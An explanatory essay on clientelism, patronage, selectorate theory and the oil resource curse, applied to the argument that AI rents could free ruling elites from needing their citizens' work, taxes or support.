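# Clientelism, patronage and the distribution of AI rents by elites

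## What clientelism and patronage are

Clientelism is the practice of giving benefits to chosen people on condition that they give political support in return. Patrons give these benefits only to get something they need. Some writers use the term "intelligence curse" for a problem that stems from the worry that advanced AI could make a small elite very rich and end its need for most citizens' work, taxes or military service. If that happened, who would the elite still have to give benefits to, and what would it give them?

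In economics, rent is income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in use, usually from controlling something scarce. If an oil well costs 20 dollars a barrel to run, including an ordinary return on the investment, and the oil sells for 70 dollars, the owner collects 50 dollars of rent per barrel. The owner could give away all 50 dollars and the oil would still flow, which makes rent convenient for buying loyalty. AI rents go to those who control advanced AI or its scarce inputs, such as chips, data centres and energy.

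### Targeting and conditions

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of clientelism. *Clientelism* (Hicken 2011), a review of the political science literature, lists four elements that recur in their definitions: a personal tie between two people, a difference in rank, repeated dealings, and contingency, meaning that each side delivers because the other has delivered or credibly promises to. Only contingency appears in every definition. Hicken therefore counts a benefit as clientelist if it goes to some people and not to others, and if receiving it depends on political support.

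Two cases from Southeast Asia show why both questions matter. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra campaigned on a 30-baht health scheme and a pause on farmers' debts. These promises targeted poor rural voters, but people who qualified got the benefits in opposition constituencies too, so Hicken does not count the promises as clientelism. In Singapore in the 1980s, the government began counting votes by ward, roughly by apartment block, and the ruling People's Action Party tied housing services to the results, so blocks that backed the opposition could expect to be last for repairs and upgrades.

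Patronage is clientelism in which the patron rewards clients with the resources of public office, mainly jobs and contracts. Many authors treat the two words as synonyms, and some reserve patronage for public jobs alone. The distinction is useful for studying a wealthy elite because a patron who holds no office has to pay out of private or party funds. For example, an AI company's owner who rewarded political supporters from the firm's profits would be practising clientelism but not patronage, which would describe a minister giving supporters government computing contracts.

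*Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes, Dunning, Nazareno and Brusco, 2013) calls a distribution programmatic if the criteria for receiving a benefit are public and actually decide who gets it. Mexico's Progresa programme, later renamed Oportunidades, meets both conditions. It pays cash to 2.5 million families under a formula in the federal budget, which requires that the household be in the poorest fifth by income and that the mother keep the children in school and take them to medical checkups. Audits find that the people on the rolls closely match these criteria. An emergency food programme in Argentina also had formal rules, but it failed the second condition because mayors' offices altered the lists of recipients to win votes. Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found partisan interference in 85 of the 127 municipalities she studied.

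If a distribution fails either test, Stokes and colleagues ask what happens to a person who takes the benefit and votes the other way. If nothing happens, the government is favouring some recipients without attaching conditions. This is usually called pork-barrel politics when it favours places rather than individuals. If the person loses the benefit, or has good reason to fear losing it, the exchange is clientelism.

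Under this scheme, a universal pension is programmatic because age decides who gets it, and a pensioner who campaigns for the opposition receives the same amount. It would stop being programmatic if clerks started deliberately losing opposition supporters' paperwork. A road in a loyal district is pork if the government chose the district for partisan reasons and didn't disclose them. Everyone can drive on it, including those who voted against the government, so it doesn't commit any individual to supporting the government in return. Singapore's housing blocks are harder to classify because they resemble the road, but a whole group of residents stood to lose out depending on how it voted.

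Paying cash for a vote is clientelism if the voter has reason to fear the consequences of not voting as agreed. Hicken also requires a continuing relationship, so under that definition a stranger who pays for a pre-marked ballot outside a polling station is buying a vote but not practicing clientelism.

A public job that disappears if the party loses is patronage. The worker therefore has a reason to vote for the party, canvass for it and bring relatives to the polls, even when the ballot is secret and nobody is watching. This incentive is weaker in a large party machine, where each worker can hope that the others will do the canvassing.

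### Why parties hire brokers, and what brokers do with the money

To attach conditions to a benefit, a party needs information about voters. A party leader in the capital cannot know who in a distant neighbourhood is wavering, who needs medicine, or who accepted a food parcel and then did not vote, but somebody who lives there might. One local organiser for the Peronists, the Argentine party that Juan Perón founded, told interviewers that after 20 years of working in the same area he knew who was a Peronist and who might be persuaded. Parties hire such people as brokers to choose clients and monitor them.

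Stokes and colleagues model the arrangement as a game. Would-be brokers first gather networks of followers by promising them benefits. Party leaders can see how many people each broker brings to a rally, but not which of those people would have voted for the party anyway. They hire the broker with the largest network and hand over a budget. If the party wins, the broker distributes the promised benefits and keeps whatever is left. This leftover is also a small rent, which the broker earns by knowing things that the leaders do not.

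A voter joins a broker's network if

κH(y + ηb) − c ≥ κH(y) + σ

The left side is what the voter gets by joining, and the right side is what they get by staying out. The voter's income is y, the benefit is b, and η measures the broker's skill at turning party goods into something the voter wants. The time and trouble of going to rallies is c. The voter's distaste for the party is σ, which is negative for its supporters. H is the usefulness of income, which rises more slowly the richer a person is, and κ is the weight the voter gives to money relative to ideology.

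A supporter of the party needs a smaller b than an opponent, because σ is lower. A poor voter needs a smaller b than a rich one, because the same parcel adds more to H. To get a feel for the size of this effect, let H be the logarithm of income. The smallest payment that will do is then

b = (y/η)(e^((c + σ)/κ) − 1)

for anyone who needs paying at all, and a voter with ten times the income costs ten times as much.

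Brokers who want large networks therefore begin with poor people who already like the party. For party leaders this is largely a waste, because loyal clients would have supported the party anyway and the same benefits might have won over indifferent voters. The leaders cannot easily stop it, since they do not know which voters are loyal and which are indifferent, election results are a noisy measure of any one broker's work, and a broker who feels badly treated may take followers to a rival.

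Brokers want their party to win, but they also want to keep money for themselves. In the model, each broker maximises p(r + R), where p is the party's chance of victory, r is the money the broker pockets and R is the value of having the party in office. Pocketing more raises r but lowers p. Brokers are most tempted to pocket money where one broker's effort barely affects the result.

To test the theory, the researchers interviewed about 800 brokers face to face, starting in 2009, in the Argentine provinces of Córdoba, Misiones and San Luis and in the urban belt around Buenos Aires. No list of brokers exists, so they drew municipalities at random, then city councillors within them, then activists from lists that the councillors supplied. Interviewers described a broker with places on 10 social programmes to give out and 40 neighbours who needed help. They told about half of the respondents,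 chosen at random, that all 40 neighbours always vote, and that some prefer the broker's party while others are indifferent. Two-thirds of this group said that the broker would favour the party's supporters, and just over 30 percent said that the broker would favour the indifferent neighbours. The other respondents had to choose between indifferent neighbours who always vote and supporters who might stay at home, and 69 percent picked the supporters.

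The comparison tests a rival explanation, that brokers reward supporters to get them to the polls. If that were the main motive, the preference for supporters should have shrunk when everybody was certain to vote, but it hardly changed. These answers are about an imaginary broker and don't show where goods actually went, but evidence on actual recipients is consistent with them. In Venezuela, Stokes and colleagues matched 483 survey respondents to a government database that recorded citizens' political leanings and whether they tended to abstain. Among regular voters, they estimated that government loyalists had a 30 percent chance of taking part in a targeted social programme, compared with about 12 percent for people whom the database listed on neither side.

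### Poverty, and the end of the machines in Britain and the United States

Poor people's votes are cheap partly because an extra peso is worth less to people as they get richer. Hicken gives other reasons. People with little to fall back on are less able to wait, so they prefer food today to a policy promised for next year. As household incomes rise, tax rates, wages and interest rates matter more, so voters lose more by trading their say over them for a parcel. Richer people also move house and change jobs more often, which breaks up the local networks that brokers work through.

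Clientelism was once common in Britain and the United States. Agents in nineteenth-century British elections bought votes for a living, and one canvasser complained that asking for votes was useless "unless you had money to give them". A boss of Tammany Hall, the New York political machine, described hurrying to fires to find rooms and clothes for families who had lost their homes.

Stokes and colleagues explain the decline largely through the calculations of party leaders. Economic growth raised the price of each vote. Where leaders could no longer tell how much each broker contributed, brokers kept more of the budget for themselves. Appealing to voters directly with policies eventually became the better strategy, and party leaders turned against their own machines. On this account, these leaders did as much to bring about reform as the outsiders who denounced corruption.

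The British and American leaders still needed votes, however. They had found a cheaper way to win them, and programmes open to everyone who qualified replaced the parcels. That history is a poor guide to what happens when an elite stops paying because it no longer needs the support.

### How much do patrons actually check?

The theory assumes that brokers can tell, at least roughly, whether clients keep their side of the bargain, which is doubtful when the ballot is secret. Nearly 80 percent of the brokers in the Argentine survey said they would realise if a neighbour they often dealt with had voted for another candidate. They said they would see it in the person's face or notice the neighbour avoiding them. But brokers have a reason to exaggerate, because their livelihood depends on a reputation for knowing such things. Voters were less sure. In a 2003 survey that Stokes and colleagues also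 report, 37 percent of Argentine respondents believed that party operatives could find out how a neighbour had voted, and 51 percent believed they could not.

More recent field research casts doubt on the idea of close monitoring. Researchers have found little checking of individual votes, little punishment of defectors, and politicians who keep handing out goods although they know that people can take them and vote as they please. In some places candidates pay well-connected brokers for their standing, and the brokers pass on token sums to protect their territory, but nobody expects anything definite in return. Hicken had already compared some vote buying to an entry fee that every serious candidate has to pay, and did not class it as clientelism because the benefit is not conditional on political support. A fair amount of what observers have called clientelism is probably vote buying of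 this kind.

Still, the objection applies mainly to one service, the secret vote. Clients do many other things for patrons in public, such as attending rallies, putting up posters and turning out for party primaries, and a leader can count how many take part. When asked what most helps a broker's career, 36 percent of the Argentine brokers named turning people out for rallies or primaries rather than for general elections. Clients can also show loyalty by publicly declaring for a candidate. Nichter and Nunnari, in *Declared Support and Clientelism*, argue that this makes clients' own promises more believable and so helps sustain exchanges that continue between elections, often where the state offers no adequate safety net. Declaring support is risky, since the candidate may lose and the winner may hold it against the client.

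*Clientelism* (Graham, Larreguy and Querubín 2026), the newest survey of the field, reviews selection and social networks alongside monitoring as things that hold clientelist relationships together. A broker who gives to people already known to be friendly has less need to check on them afterwards, which may be another reason to favour loyalists. The dispute over monitoring also matters much less outside elections, since a patron who pays for guards, for example, can see whether they have turned up.

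### A job as a promise that patrons will keep

The two halves of the exchange rarely happen at the same time, so whoever delivers first has to trust the other. A client can take the money and vote for someone else, or a patron can take the vote and fail to keep the promise. Hicken points out that the parties are also unequal in their power to punish cheating. A patron loses little by cutting off one client, while a client acting alone can do almost nothing to a patron who breaks his word.

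The economists James Robinson and Thierry Verdier addressed both halves of the problem in *The Political Economy of Clientelism* (2013). One of their examples is a politician who gave voters a left shoe before the election and the right shoe after it. A single shoe is useless, so voters still wanted the second one on polling day, and the politician had little to gain by keeping it. Few benefits work this way, and promised cash does not, because a politician only loses money by paying it once the votes are in.

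Robinson and Verdier's general answer is employment. A job is selective and reversible: the patron can give it to one person and not another, and can take it away. It is also credible, because the patron still benefits from the client's work after the election. The client has less reason to cheat, too. If a rival would give the job to somebody else, the client's future income depends on this patron staying in power, so nobody has to check how the client voted.

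A case from the Argentine province of Córdoba illustrates how patronage can be withdrawn. When the Peronist governor and his wife, who served in his cabinet, divorced in 2005, the provincial party split too. A party worker who had stood for the city council on the wife's list told Stokes and colleagues that on 31 December a thousand letters went out to public workers, informing them that they no longer had a place in the government.

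Credibility is the more fragile property, because it depends on the client's labour being worth something to the patron. If a machine could do the same work for less, the patron would gain nothing by keeping the promise after the vote, and the client would have no more reason to believe a promise of a job than a promise of cash.

In Robinson and Verdier's model, clientelism is most attractive to politicians where productivity is low and inequality is high. People who can earn little elsewhere give up little by taking a government job, so a modest wage is enough to secure their loyalty, and the economy loses little output when they move. Clientelism is still inefficient, because the government hires people for their loyalty with money it could have spent on public goods. The more politicians would lose by leaving office, the more supporters they hire to stay in power, which increases the waste.

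## How the size of the ruling coalition sets the price of loyalty

Robinson and Verdier explain why a politician might reward supporters with jobs. Selectorate theory deals with how many supporters a leader has to reward and how much each can demand. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

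Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. They call the sizes of the two groups S and W. Under a directly elected president, S is roughly the adult population and W is half of it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, point out that a British-style prime minister needs half the voters in half the districts, so W is a quarter of S. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W a few senior officials and generals. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, also applies it to companies, counting shareholders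 as a selectorate because they vote.

Members of a winning coalition can be rich or poor, whereas the clients of Argentina's brokers are mostly poor. Their support is worth buying because the leader would lose power without it. A ruler with ten essential supporters knows them all and needs no broker to find or watch them. The ruler may also keep them content with good courts or clean water, but the exchange is then not clientelist, because everyone else benefits too.

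### Private goods for a few, public goods for many

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when a leader would choose to spend on public goods or private goods. The leader has a budget of 1,000 in each period. Each unit spent on public goods is worth 0.05 to every person in the country. The W members of the coalition split private goods equally, so each unit spent on them is worth 1/W to each member.

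If the whole budget of 1,000 goes on public goods, everyone gets a benefit worth 50. If it goes on private goods for the coalition's W members, each gets an equal share. Members prefer the private goods when W is 10, because each gets 100, but prefer the public goods when W is 100, because each share is only 10. Their preference switches at W = 20, where a share is worth 50. In a country of 10,000 people, the public goods would be worth 500,000 in total, yet a coalition of ten would still prefer to divide up the 1,000.

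In the full model, each extra unit of public or private goods is worth less than the one before, so leaders provide a mixture, and the share of public goods rises gradually with W. Many real policies are also mixtures. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Robert Bates's work on African governments whose marketing boards bought crops at fixed prices below the world price, then kept farmers producing with cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. The government could choose which farmers got the fertiliser, whereas a higher crop price would have helped all of them.

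### Why replaceable supporters are cheap

The leader needs to spend only enough of the budget to stop supporters from leaving for a rival. A challenger can offer to spend all of it in the first period but, like any patron, cannot credibly promise later rewards. In the model, leaders have personal preferences among the members of the selectorate, and nobody knows a challenger's preferences until the challenger takes office. The new leader then rebuilds the coalition from favourites. Someone who helped with the takeover has only a W/S chance of keeping a place, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate, while the incumbent's supporters already know they are among the incumbent's favourites.

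Take W = 10, with private goods only, and suppose that people value a payment next period at 0.9 of the same payment today. If the incumbent pays each member x in every period, that stream is worth 10x. The challenger offers each member 100 now and then, with probability W/S, the usual rate x from the next period on. Members stay loyal if the incumbent pays at least the x that solves

10x = 100 + 9(W/S)x

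A leader needs ten coalition members and has 1,000 available to spend. If the selectorate is 1,000, a defector has a 1 percent chance of a lasting place, so the leader has to pay each member about 10.1 and keeps about 899. If the selectorate is 20, the chance is 50 percent, the payment rises to about 18.2, and the leader keeps about 818. Members accept less in the larger selectorate because they would probably never get their income back if they left.

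Solving the equation for the whole coalition's pay, with a budget R and a discount factor δ, gives

Wx = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

Even if S is enormous, the leader must still pay the ten members about 100 in total to compete with the challenger's one-off payment. The price also rises with the leader's budget. If the budget grows to 10,000, each member's price goes from 10.1 to about 101, because a challenger could now offer each member 1,000. The leader's own share grows in proportion, to about 8,990. Patient supporters are cheaper than impatient ones because they put more weight on the income they might lose. If δ falls to 0.5, the price in the large selectorate rises to about 50. The full model has the same pattern as long as W is no more than about half of S.

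Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, where almost anyone could in principle join the coalition. Coalition members would prefer a smaller selectorate, but they may share the leader's wish to shrink the coalition if they expect to stay in it. In the example with S = 1,000, reducing the coalition (W) from 10 to 5 roughly doubles the pay of those who remain.

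Nobody wants to be one of the other five. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that leaders therefore have to carry out purges without warning. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who called Iraq's leading officials together six days after becoming president in July 1979 and announced that he had discovered a plot. He named 68 of those present, one at a time, and armed guards removed those reluctant to leave. The officials he had not named began to cheer. The regime later executed 22 of the 68.

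If supporters are loyal because they know their places are safe, a new leader should be weaker than an established one. Data on leaders' time in office fit this. In their study of government finance, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that a leader with a very small coalition is less than a sixth as likely to lose power after five years as in the first month. For leaders with the largest coalitions, the risk falls by only about 4 percent over the same period.

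### Revenue that needs no citizens' work

In the model so far, people outside the coalition have no influence on the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added that these people matter because they pay taxes and may revolt. Public goods such as roads and education make people more productive, which raises tax revenue. Some public goods, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call coordination goods, also help people organise against the government. Examples are a free press and freedom of assembly.

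Let g be the level of public goods and ρ(g) the chance that a revolt succeeds, which rises with g. Let V(g) be the value to citizens of the public goods they already have, B what they expect from a successful revolt, and k the cost of taking part. In outline, citizens revolt if

ρ(g)(B − V(g)) > k

Public goods make it easier for people to revolt but also give them less reason to. Leaders with very small coalitions are fairly safe because the people outside cannot organise, and leaders with very large ones are fairly safe because most people are content. In a numerical illustration by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, revolt is a danger for leaders with coalitions of between 39 and 662. These leaders can provide more public goods to remove the desire to revolt, or fewer to remove the ability. In the illustration, leaders with coalitions below 494 prefer to provide fewer.

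Cutting public goods lowers tax revenue, because people who cannot travel, meet or read the news produce less. A leader whose income comes from oil or foreign aid loses little revenue this way. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call such income "free resources", since it does not depend on citizens' work. Free resources also give citizens in a small-coalition country more reason to revolt, because they get little of the money now and could expect much more of it under a democracy. In the model, the ruler usually responds by cutting coordination goods further, which makes revolt harder and sacrifices little revenue.

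To test this, the two researchers compared countries where riots, strikes and other signs of revolt had increased over five years with countries where they had decreased. Where the threat was growing and the coalition was very small, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation in an index of coordination goods five years later. Where the coalition was large, the extra money made no significant difference. The model predicts little effect where the threat is shrinking, but the estimated effect of oil was at least as large there. Oil may therefore weaken the press and civil liberties for reasons that have little to do with an immediate fear of revolt.

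For leaders with small coalitions, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP roughly halves the risk of losing office. The same amount of oil income cuts the risk by about 20 percent, although this estimate is no longer significant once the model includes aid. In the largest-coalition systems, neither kind of income has a detectable effect. Similarly, Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorships, report that more oil is associated with less press freedom in dictatorships but not in democracies. Their explanation is that a dictator without oil needs a freer press to find out whether officials are doing their jobs.

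Coordination goods do seem dangerous to such rulers. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake, which no ruler can plan for, raised a measure of protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-step improvement in press freedom, such as from "not free" to "partially free", had a slightly larger effect.

A leader who needs no taxes still has to deal with the population, but may do so by making revolt harder instead of paying people not to revolt. Leaders also face threats from elite insiders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders open up the political system when the masses are the greater threat and concentrate power when elites are. Insiders are often the greater threat. Egorov and Sonin cite Milan Svolik's data on 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, which show that 205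 fell to coups.

### Loyal subordinates or competent ones

Selectorate theory treats coalition members as interchangeable, but rulers also need subordinates who are good at their work. Egorov and Sonin use a simple model to show why competent subordinates can be harder to keep loyal.

A dictator faces a challenge that is weak with probability θ and otherwise strong. A strong challenge succeeds only if the dictator's chief lieutenant changes sides. The lieutenant always recognises a strong challenge, but recognises a weak one only with probability λ, which measures competence. When the challenge looks strong, the challengers offer a bribe b. A lieutenant who joins a losing side suffers a punishment c, but nobody can punish a lieutenant who joins the winners. Betrayal pays if

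b > θc(1 − λ)/(1 − θ)

Suppose that weak and strong challenges are equally likely and that c is 100. A lieutenant with λ = 0.2 will not change sides for less than 80, because a challenge that looks strong may well be weak. One with λ = 0.9 will change sides for anything over 10. The better judge of danger is more useful to the dictator, who wastes less on false alarms, but is also cheaper for an enemy to buy. An insecure dictator may therefore prefer a mediocre lieutenant.

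Evidence from China suggests that rulers sometimes trade competence for loyalty. Egorov and Sonin cite Bai and Zhou's finding that the purges of the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. Mattingly studied 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that the leadership favoured political loyalists over officers with combat experience when it worried more about threats at home than abroad. According to Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, the party appears to have eased the problem after Mao by rotating officials between posts and promoting them from within. But other researchers find that personal connections matter a great deal for promotion at the very top.

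To secure loyalty, a ruler may therefore accept bad advice and poor administration as well as spend money. The model also qualifies the idea that replaceable supporters are cheap, because a large selectorate makes it easy to find another loyalist but may contain few people who can run an army.

### Does the evidence show that coalition size matters?

The 2003 book supported the theory with dozens of regressions, in which larger coalitions were associated with more growth, better health and more civil liberties. These regressions estimate W from a country's institutions, not from a count of supporters. A country gets one point for each of four features: a civilian regime, a chief executive who did not inherit office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election, open recruitment to that office, and competitive parties. The data for most of these features come from the same database as a standard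 index of democracy, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.8.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that *The Logic of Political Survival* had not separated the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. The book's regressions controlled only for the part of the democracy score that W (the size of the winning coalition) and S (the size of the selectorate) could not predict. All the variation that democracy and W had in common therefore counted as an effect of W, as if democracy had been left out. In the original regression for government spending, a move from the smallest to the largest coalition was associated with a rise in spending of about 2.3 percent of GDP. When Clarke and Stone used the actual democracy and income figures, the same move was associated with a fall of about 4.5 percent. Of 70 estimates, 28 lost statistical significance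 and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, conceded the point about method but not the conclusion. Their *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008) reports new tests that control for the parts of democracy not already in W, the measure of coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, for 28 of 31 public and private goods. This is a substantial recovery for the theory, but because W itself consists of features of democracy, the result mainly shows that those features are associated with better public provision, and the number of essential supporters may or may not be the reason.

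The problem is more basic for dictatorships. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, question whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts where formal rules for replacing a leader do not exist or do not matter. The original model offers a partial answer by defining an autocracy's selectorate as the people whose military rank or party membership lets them install or remove leaders. But rank does not show whose support is essential. A ruler may be able to dismiss a defence minister but still depend on the colonel who commands the palace guard.

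Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a new measure from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions, and tested it against eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. A finer measure can separate regimes that could get the same score on the old five-point scale, such as a junta with 10 essential supporters and one with 500. Clarke and Stone also found a correlation of 0.99 between the old measures of W and W/S, so researchers cannot use those data to tell whether supporters are cheap because there are few of them or because the leader could easily replace them.

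## The argument that AI rents free rulers from their citizens

Oil gives some governments an income that hardly depends on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that advanced AI could do the same for governments that now rely on taxes on wages, including those of rich democracies.

Drago and Laine consider what happens if AI does most paid work better and more cheaply than people. Money that used to go to workers then goes as rent to the few companies that control AI, to their chip and energy suppliers, and to the states that can tax them. Drago and Laine also hold that powerful organisations look after ordinary people only because people bring in taxes or profits and can endanger a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. Once machines bring in the money, they argue, a government gains nothing by paying for schools, roads or unemployment benefits,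 so it stops. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource wealth tends to worsen growth, government or living standards.

A common objection is that some jobs will survive because people want humans to do them. Most parents, for instance, would rather have a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that a government with no use for educated workers has no reason to fund the school. They also expect AI's resource curse to be stronger than oil's. Oil states need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, but AI could do all of that work. Rulers who expect the oil to run out also have a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI would not run out.

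A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still fear their votes or their anger, so the argument holds only if AI also protects rulers from both.

In their essay, Drago and Laine mostly predict that rulers will neglect their citizens, and they write little about whom a ruler would still pay. Small paid coalitions appear in a passage they quote from *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), in which the political scientists Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich regimes to form "narrow kleptocratic coalitions" unless something threatens them. The closest thing to such a coalition in the later chapters is in a footnote on Russia in the 1990s, when a few businessmen grew enormously rich and they and President Yeltsin came to depend on each other. Vladimir Putin later freed himself from the businessmen's influence.

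### Would AI earn lasting rents?

An AI company can have high revenue and earn little rent. Suppose a company takes in 100 billion dollars a year and spends 40 billion on running its models and 50 billion on developing better ones. If its customers would leave for a rival with a better model, the company must keep spending the 50 billion to stay in business, so its owners can give away at most 10 billion a year without losing future income. The owner of an oil well does not have this problem, because next year's oil will be as good as this year's no matter what other producers do.

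The size of AI rents depends on competition. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes two cases. In one, advanced AI continues to need enormous investment and secret know-how, which protects a few leading companies from rivals. A firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its business around AI cannot easily go back, so its AI supplier can raise the price and take much of the gain. The US government may also shield the leading companies, because it wants to stay ahead of China and competition would reduce the profits that pay for research. In the other case, anyone can run capable AI cheaply, and the leading companies lose most of their power over prices. Carvalho thought this had become much more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, R1, and showed that a rival could match the leading American models with less computing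 power.

Drago and Laine themselves count on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to hold prices down. If these models are a few months behind the best ones, the companies selling the best ones can charge extra only for work that a slightly older model cannot do. Cheaper models could increase demand for chips, electricity and data centres, and some of the rent may then go to the owners of whichever is scarcest, who could raise their prices. If this money went to many firms in several countries, a ruler would find it harder to collect and spend on supporters.

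A government could neglect its citizens even without AI rents, by living on taxes on the ordinary profits of automated firms. Carvalho thinks that elites would lose their reasons to support public education even if AI companies faced strong competition. But ordinary profits give a ruler less to hand out, since firms stop investing if the government takes too much. Competition therefore weakens the claim that rulers will have vast sums for their supporters more than it weakens the claim that they will neglect everyone else.

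*The Intelligence Curse* includes a test that does not require measuring rents. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining brings in about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards these proportions elsewhere as a sign that the curse is taking hold. Corporate tax revenue can also rise for other reasons, such as a higher tax rate, so revenue from AI companies and their suppliers would be a better indicator. Even that would show only how little a state depends on its citizens' work, not how it treats them. Norway, for example, has put its oil money into a fund worth more than 300,000 dollars per person.

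Many governments might never collect much from AI. Carvalho points out that an AI company could hold its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries for using it, leaving little taxable profit in the countries where its customers are. Those countries' governments would lose income tax as people lost their jobs and gain little revenue to replace it. They might well neglect their citizens, but from lack of money rather than because AI rents had freed them from needing citizens' support, and they would have little money to buy anyone's loyalty.

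### What rulers did with oil money

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents and little from taxing its people's work. Some political scientists expect the rulers of such states to keep the whole population quiet with generous welfare, a form of co-optation. Others, including the selectorate theorists, expect rulers to share the money with a few supporters and neglect everyone else.

Eibl and Hertog found an example of each in Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource rents of just over $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's small entourage kept the oil money. The comparison is rough, because Equatorial Guinea became a large oil producer only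 in the 1990s, but mortality there was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010.

After oil was discovered in Oman in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said refused to spend much of the income on his people. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. By then a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had turned Marxist and aimed to take over the whole country, and a second group soon began organising elsewhere. In July 1970 the Sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Under Qaboos, the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and clinics from 13 to 29.

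Qaboos, the new Sultan, also kept spending heavily on the army, which had defeated the rebels in Dhofar by 1976. He was generous to rebels who changed sides. That was closer to clientelism than the schools were, because the rebels had to switch their loyalty to benefit.

Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers pay for welfare when an organised movement with mass support tries to take over the central government. Schools and clinics can win away its followers, but they do not satisfy separatists who want their own state. Rulers can deal with elite rivals more cheaply, by giving them a share of the rents. Oil makes welfare easier to afford because the ruler can pay for both soldiers and schools without taxing rich allies.

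To test this on other countries, the two researchers used V-Dem's ratings of movements that want to overthrow the political system. They counted a country as threatened from the first year in which such a movement posed a substantial danger. They then used the generalised synthetic control method to estimate how health and schooling would have developed in each threatened oil state without the threat, combining data from unthreatened oil states to match its earlier trend. Over the 15 years after a threat to the centre began, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than the estimate. Access to health care and education also became more equal, although the results for primary enrolment were mixed. There was no consistent improvement after separatist threats, or after threats of any kind in countries without oil. A second statistical method gave broadly similar results.

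The finding may not carry over to AI income. It did not hold when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil with mineral income or foreign aid, though those revenues were much smaller. It held for left-wing movements, which tend to demand redistribution, but not for the few religious and fascist ones. They also could not establish whether unthreatened oil states treat their people worse than states without oil do, the comparison that matters most for the intelligence curse.

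Rulers can also spend the revenue from a resource boom on jobs for supporters. *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse* (2006), by James Robinson, Ragnar Torvik and Thierry Verdier, models this choice. In the model, a boom makes office more valuable and gives the incumbent more money for winning the next election. The incumbent therefore hires more supporters, and the output lost through this hiring can outweigh the gain from the boom. Countries whose institutions limit such hiring gain from the boom overall. Because the incumbent hires supporters to win elections, the model gives no reason to expect similar hiring by a ruler who no longer needs votes.

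### Is there a resource curse?

In a 2011 article, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and compared each with its own past. They found no general tendency for oil and mineral income to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the oil profit until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s. They found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after that change.

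If Andersen and Ross are right, rents free a ruler from citizens only once the ruler controls the rents. A government that could not tax or seize the profits of AI companies would still need its taxpayers, as the governments of oil-producing countries did before the 1970s.

Researchers also disagree about the effect on living standards. Most studies find worse health and schooling in resource-rich countries, but Eibl and Hertog explain that many of these control for GDP per head, which oil raises. Suppose oil lifts a country's income from 3,000 to 15,000 dollars per head and its schools improve a little. A study that controls for GDP compares it with countries that reached 15,000 dollars through industry and probably built good schools on the way, so oil appears to have harmed schooling. The right comparison is with the same country without oil, which nobody can observe. A few studies control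 only for conditions that existed before the resource income, and find that resources improved human development.

Drago and Laine's claim that rentier states do worse for ordinary people is therefore less certain than they suggest. But a ruler can spend somewhat more on citizens and still keep most of the money, so rulers could still neglect their citizens even if the average effect were positive.

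### Would rulers still fear a revolt?

Drago and Laine discuss Oman and give three reasons why fear of revolt would not protect people from the intelligence curse. Rulers who build a welfare state out of fear would still have an incentive to neglect their people. They could also return to repression later. Finally, AI could help them detect nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

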